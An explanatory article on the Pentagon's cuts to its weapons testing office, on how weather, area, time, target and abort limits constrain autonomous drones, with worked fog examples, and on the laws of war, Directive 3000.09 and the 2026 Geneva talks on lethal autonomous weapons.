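The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, independently checks whether new weapons work before troops receive them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Counts of the earlier staff differ, but all imply a cut of more than half. By January 2026 the office had 45 civilian posts. Its land warfare unit had recovered least, with 5 posts compared with 19 before the order, according to figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

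Hegseth called the eliminated functions redundant and expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He later said that the Pentagon meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". This has some logic, since soldiers can die waiting for a weapon that would have protected them. But a weapon fielded with an undiscovered fault also increases operational risk.

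The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some had completed their tests, merged or been cancelled, so the fall overstates the loss of scrutiny. A greater concern for new technology is that, as of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast track for new weapons. Its staff told GAO that they now had more programmes to assess, often outside their expertise. They said this raised the risk of weapons with undocumented shortfalls reaching troops (Breaking Defense, *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 2026). GAO did not identify a weapon with such a fault that had already reached troops.

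One of the gaps in testers' expertise is electronic warfare, which includes jamming. Testers need to understand it to determine whether jamming, terrain or a software error caused a drone to crash into a hill.

In 2026 the office also removed its annual reports from public view. An official said adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of US weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The concern is reasonable, since an enemy who reads that a drone fails in fog learns when to attack. But critics see the removal as part of a wider effort to reduce oversight. Without the reports, outsiders are less likely to find out whether anyone tested the drone in fog.

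## Rules and technical limits on use

Armies cannot test a weapon in every kind of weather, so they have to restrict its use. They can set minimum weather conditions for launch, limit where and for how long the weapon operates, shorten its list of targets, program it to abort when its confidence level is low, and fit a device that destroys or disarms it if it gets lost. Most of these limits rely on the same sensors and software that bad weather impairs.

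### Weather, area, time and target

A minimum visibility keeps drones on the ground when their cameras would detect too little. The contrast formula shows how to set one. If the recognition software needs 20 percent of the clear-air contrast at 500 metres, the visibility V has to satisfy

exp(−3.9 × 500/V) ≥ 0.2, so V ≥ 1,950/1.61 ≈ 1,200 metres

The 20 percent figure is an assumption, and an army would have to find the real value in tests. The limit fails if the crew measures visibility at the launch site while the target lies in a foggy valley. It also does not protect against low sun or thermal crossover, which occur in clear air.

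A bounded area is meant to keep a weapon away from homes, but a drone that misjudges its position may attack outside the boundary. Moving the boundary inward on every side by the possible position error, e, partly remedies this. If the original area is a square with sides of length L, the drone may then attack only inside a smaller square with an area of (L − 2e)². The table shows the result for sides of 2 kilometres.

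| Possible position error | Area where the drone may attack |
|---|---|
| 0 m | 4 km² |
| 300 m | about 2 km² |
| 600 m | 0.6 km² |
| 1,000 m | none |

In an unmeasured crosswind of 5 metres per second, the drone's position error grows by 300 metres a minute. At that rate, the drone may not attack anywhere after 3 minutes and 20 seconds without a fresh position fix. This rule works only if the drone estimates its error correctly, which it cannot do after a false terrain match.

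A time limit is more reliable, because the drone needs only a clock to apply it. It also limits how far a lost drone can fly. A drone with an airspeed of 100 kilometres an hour and a tailwind of 20 kilometres an hour covers at most 20 kilometres in ten minutes. A short limit also means that less time has passed since the last human check. In a headwind, however, the time may run out just before the drone reaches its target, with the warhead still on board.

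Restricting target types reduces false positives. Suppose an area has 600 civilian cars and trucks, and the software mistakes 5 percent of them for military trucks and 0.5 percent for tanks. A drone allowed to attack both military trucks and tanks would have 33 false targets, while one allowed to attack only tanks would have three. The restriction doesn't prevent attacks on a tractor that the software labels a tank, or on a real tank whose crew is trying to surrender. Its effect also depends on which target types the users allow, and in Zaporizhzhia these apparently included propane tanks.

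### Aborting and disarming

Aborting when the confidence score is low prevents attacks on doubtful matches, but not on wrong matches with high scores, like those made by the US Air Force's missile-finding software.

Developers can also require the same match in several pictures in a row. If glare causes a false match in 10 percent of pictures, independently each time, the chance of five in a row is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. But a snow-covered tractor that looks like a tank in one picture will probably look like one in all five, so the extra pictures add little protection.

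A drone also needs distance to abort an attack. One that can accelerate sideways at 10 m/s² takes √(2 × 10/10) ≈ 1.4 seconds to move 10 metres aside. At 100 kilometres an hour, it flies 39 metres forward in that time. If a vehicle emerges from the fog 15 metres ahead, the drone will hit it or explode beside it even if the software aborts the attack immediately.

After an abort, the drone still carries a live warhead. Self-destruction stops a lost drone from continuing its search and leaves no live warhead under the snow, but over a village it causes an explosion among civilians. Disarming the warhead avoids the explosion but leaves the explosive in place, and whoever finds the drone cannot tell that it has been disarmed.

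A 1996 international protocol on mines sets a precedent for judging such devices. It allows no more than 10 percent of anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance to fail to self-destruct within 30 days. With a backup that deactivates the mine, no more than 1 in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. If 10 percent of the self-destruct devices fail, the backup may fail in only 1 percent of those cases, since 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001. A drone that met the same standard by this calculation could still miss it in winter if cold or moisture disabled both devices together.

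### A launch into thickening fog

Suppose a commander wants to attack armoured vehicles parked beside a wood 20 kilometres away. The drone takes 12 minutes to get there and needs visibility of at least 1,200 metres. Visibility at launch is 3 kilometres, so the commander approves the attack. But fog is forming, and it halves the visibility every six minutes.

| Minutes after launch | Visibility | Contrast left at 500 m | Event |
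|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 m | 52% | The drone takes off |
| 6 | 1,500 m | 27% | Hills cut the radio link |
| 8 | about 1,200 m | about 20% | Visibility falls to the minimum |
| 12 | 750 m | 7% | The drone reaches the search area |

Without a working link, the commander cannot recall the drone in the eighth minute, and the only limits on it are those the crew loaded before launch.

| Limit | Without a radio link | What it depends on |
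|---|---|---|
| Minimum visibility at launch | No further effect | A measurement that is now 12 minutes old |
| Visibility check on board | Works | Software that can detect fog |
| Permitted area | Works | The calculated position |
| Time limit | Works | A clock |
| Target types | Works | The recognition software |
| Abort on low confidence | Works | Calibration in fog |
| Recall by the commander | Fails | The link |
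| Self-destruction on a timer | Works | A clock, power and a working fuze |

Losing the link only prevents operators from recalling the drone, but fog can weaken the visibility check, the target restriction and the abort rule at the same time. If the drone navigates by camera, fog can also make its position estimate unreliable. Of the limits on board, only the time limit and the self-destruct timer do not depend on what the drone's sensors can detect.

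The commander mistakenly applied the minimum to visibility at launch instead of on arrival. If visibility might halve every six minutes, a 12-minute flight requires 1,200 × 2² = 4,800 metres at launch. A crew 10 kilometres from the target would need only 2,400 metres, so moving the launch site closer would have made the attack possible within the limit. Waiting for the fog to clear might also have made it possible, if the vehicles had stayed where they were.

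### What the laws of war require

The rule of distinction requires armed forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precautions in attack help an army obey both rules. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and call the attack off if the target turns out to be civilian.

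Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review new weapons to determine whether international law would prohibit their use in some or all circumstances. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) calls these reviews an obligation for "many states" rather than all, because some have never joined the protocol. Neither the United States nor Türkiye is a party, but US policy still requires legal reviews.

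None of these rules expressly forbids launching a weapon in conditions it has not been tested in. Whether such a launch breaks the law depends on what the commander knew, who was nearby and what else the commander could have done. A mistaken attack is not automatically a violation, because the commander's decision is judged on the information reasonably available at the time.

An untested drone sent against a warship far out at sea endangers few civilians, even if it behaves unpredictably in a storm. Sending the same drone over villages in its first snowfall is much harder to justify. A commander who does not know how often it mistakes tractors for tanks in snow cannot reliably estimate the expected civilian harm, and may be using a weapon whose effects cannot be limited. If a piloted drone or a day's delay would have achieved the same result, launching the untested drone probably breaches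 the duty to take feasible precautions.

The commander in the fog example is an intermediate case. The drone had passed its tests at visibilities above 1,200 metres, and the fog came later. If fog was forecast and nobody checked the forecast, the precautions were poor. If nobody could have foreseen the fog and the drone carried a visibility check that had worked in trials, the launch was probably lawful even if it ended badly. The word "feasible" also allows for necessity, because soldiers about to be overrun have fewer alternatives than staff planning a raid for next week.

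Reviewers bear part of the responsibility. If a drone has been tested only in summer, an army that expects to fight through the winter should either test it in winter conditions before approving it or approve it only for summer use. Otherwise an officer at the front has to decide within minutes whether to use it in winter, a question the reviewers had months to examine.

### What Directive 3000.09 demands

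US policy is stricter than the general law on this point. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires commanders to use autonomous weapons in a manner consistent with their design, testing and certification. A commander who launched a drone in fog when it had been tested only in clear air would find it hard to meet that requirement, even if the launch was lawful.

The directive also requires realistic testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic operational environments and against an enemy who adapts, but it does not list weather conditions. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time, area and environmental limits that its users intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get the operator's input before continuing, and stopping is the only option when hills have cut the link to the operator.

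Several provisions deal with changing conditions. Testers must confirm that the software can be retrained quickly on new data, as Maven's had to be for snow in Ukraine. The armed services must watch for changes in the environment that call for more tests. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding, and an approved weapon needs a new review if its intended environment differs substantially from the one they approved. A move from desert to Arctic would presumably require a new review, but it is less clear whether a seasonal change such as a wet autumn would.

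The directive sets a duty to minimise failures, but defines this as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. The definition is reasonable for a weapon, but the directive gives no acceptable rate, which testers need to calculate how many trials to run.

Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the senior review if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects. This exemption could cover air defences such as Patriot, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for other weapons in an urgent military need. Weapons under either exception must still be tested.

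The directive dates from 2012 and, as of March 2026, had last been updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered a new update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Just Security described the update as pending in July, and no revised version seems to have become public since, though the deadline was 3 September. The testing rules may therefore change.

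Other orders aim to speed up reviews. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo of 28 September on weapons against drones. The memo calls for legal reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. It also bars the military services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Using a system in winter for the first time could count as such a change, but someone would have to point it out.

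### The text agreed in Geneva

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states and protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, the convention's group of governmental experts agreed by consensus on a non-binding text that sets out elements for a possible instrument.

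It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by its operator. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, distinguished between a particular formation and a whole class of targets, as the US directive does. A weapon that picks its own targets from a class fits the description, even if soldiers chose the class.

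The phrase "operating together" may cover more than some states intended. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari recalls that earlier drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated". That wording excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without the data. Under the new wording, Sari argues, equipment might count as part of the weapon, and need a legal review, merely because it could feed into an autonomous attack. Reviewing such equipment would help prevent accidents in bad weather, because launch limits depend on accurate visibility readings.

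The wording on predictability changed several times. An early draft asked states to ensure that a weapon's effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to its users. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dropped these four terms but still required that users be able to adequately anticipate and control the effects. By July 2026 the terms were back. On 3 September the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not accept them as agreed legal terms, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The final version leaves them out, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes.

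The chair's summary retains a weaker requirement, that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. An army may understand that its drone is unreliable in snow without making it any more reliable.

The December draft asked states to limit a weapon's types of targets, the duration and geographical scope of its operation, and the number of attacks it can carry out by itself, and to keep it within a defined perimeter. Users had to be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or it had to destroy or neutralise itself. The draft also said the weapon must not significantly change its own mission limits without human intervention.

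The final text probably keeps some version of the limits on place and duration. Human Rights Watch does not list them among the deletions. The chair also said on 3 September that part of the passage on human control stayed close to the group's 2023 report, which recommended limits on target types, duration and scope. But delegations were to renegotiate that passage the same night, so it is uncertain how strong the final wording is.

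### Whether new rules should bind

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues for a binding treaty. The ICRC wants a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires, backed by tests in realistic and variable environments. It also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, because it can hardly imagine realistic combat in which they would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to wounded or surrendering soldiers.

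The ICRC would limit autonomous attacks on objects to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Its example of an excluded object is a civilian bus, which may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers but is protected again once it returns to civilian use. A weapon that matches shapes cannot detect that change, whereas a tank seldom changes its role in this way. The restriction does not help software distinguish a tank from a tractor in snow, so the testing requirement is also needed.

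Russia and the United States oppose new binding rules, arguing that existing law is sufficient, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia said that humanitarian law already applies in full to these weapons and that it had heard no convincing argument for further bans. The United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also records Russia's view that the weapons can reduce harm and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States also prefers national guidelines and sought flexibility on human judgment even in the non-binding text.

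Existing law already prohibits a reckless launch into fog over a town, but it mostly applies case by case and lets each government decide, usually in secret, how much testing is enough. A treaty could set minimum duties before any accident happens. A treaty alone would not let outsiders check compliance, because they can't see how an army tests its software or what weather limits it loads into a drone.

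In November 2026 the convention's review conference postponed the question, telling the experts to develop an instrument during 2027 and 2028 and to recommend its legal form in 2028, Anews reports. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that in October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call to negotiate an instrument.

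Such majorities are not enough to adopt a protocol in Geneva, because the convention works by consensus and a single state can block one. Supporters could move the negotiations to the General Assembly, where they would not need everyone's consent. But a treaty from there would bind only the states that joined it, and Russia and the United States could stay out.
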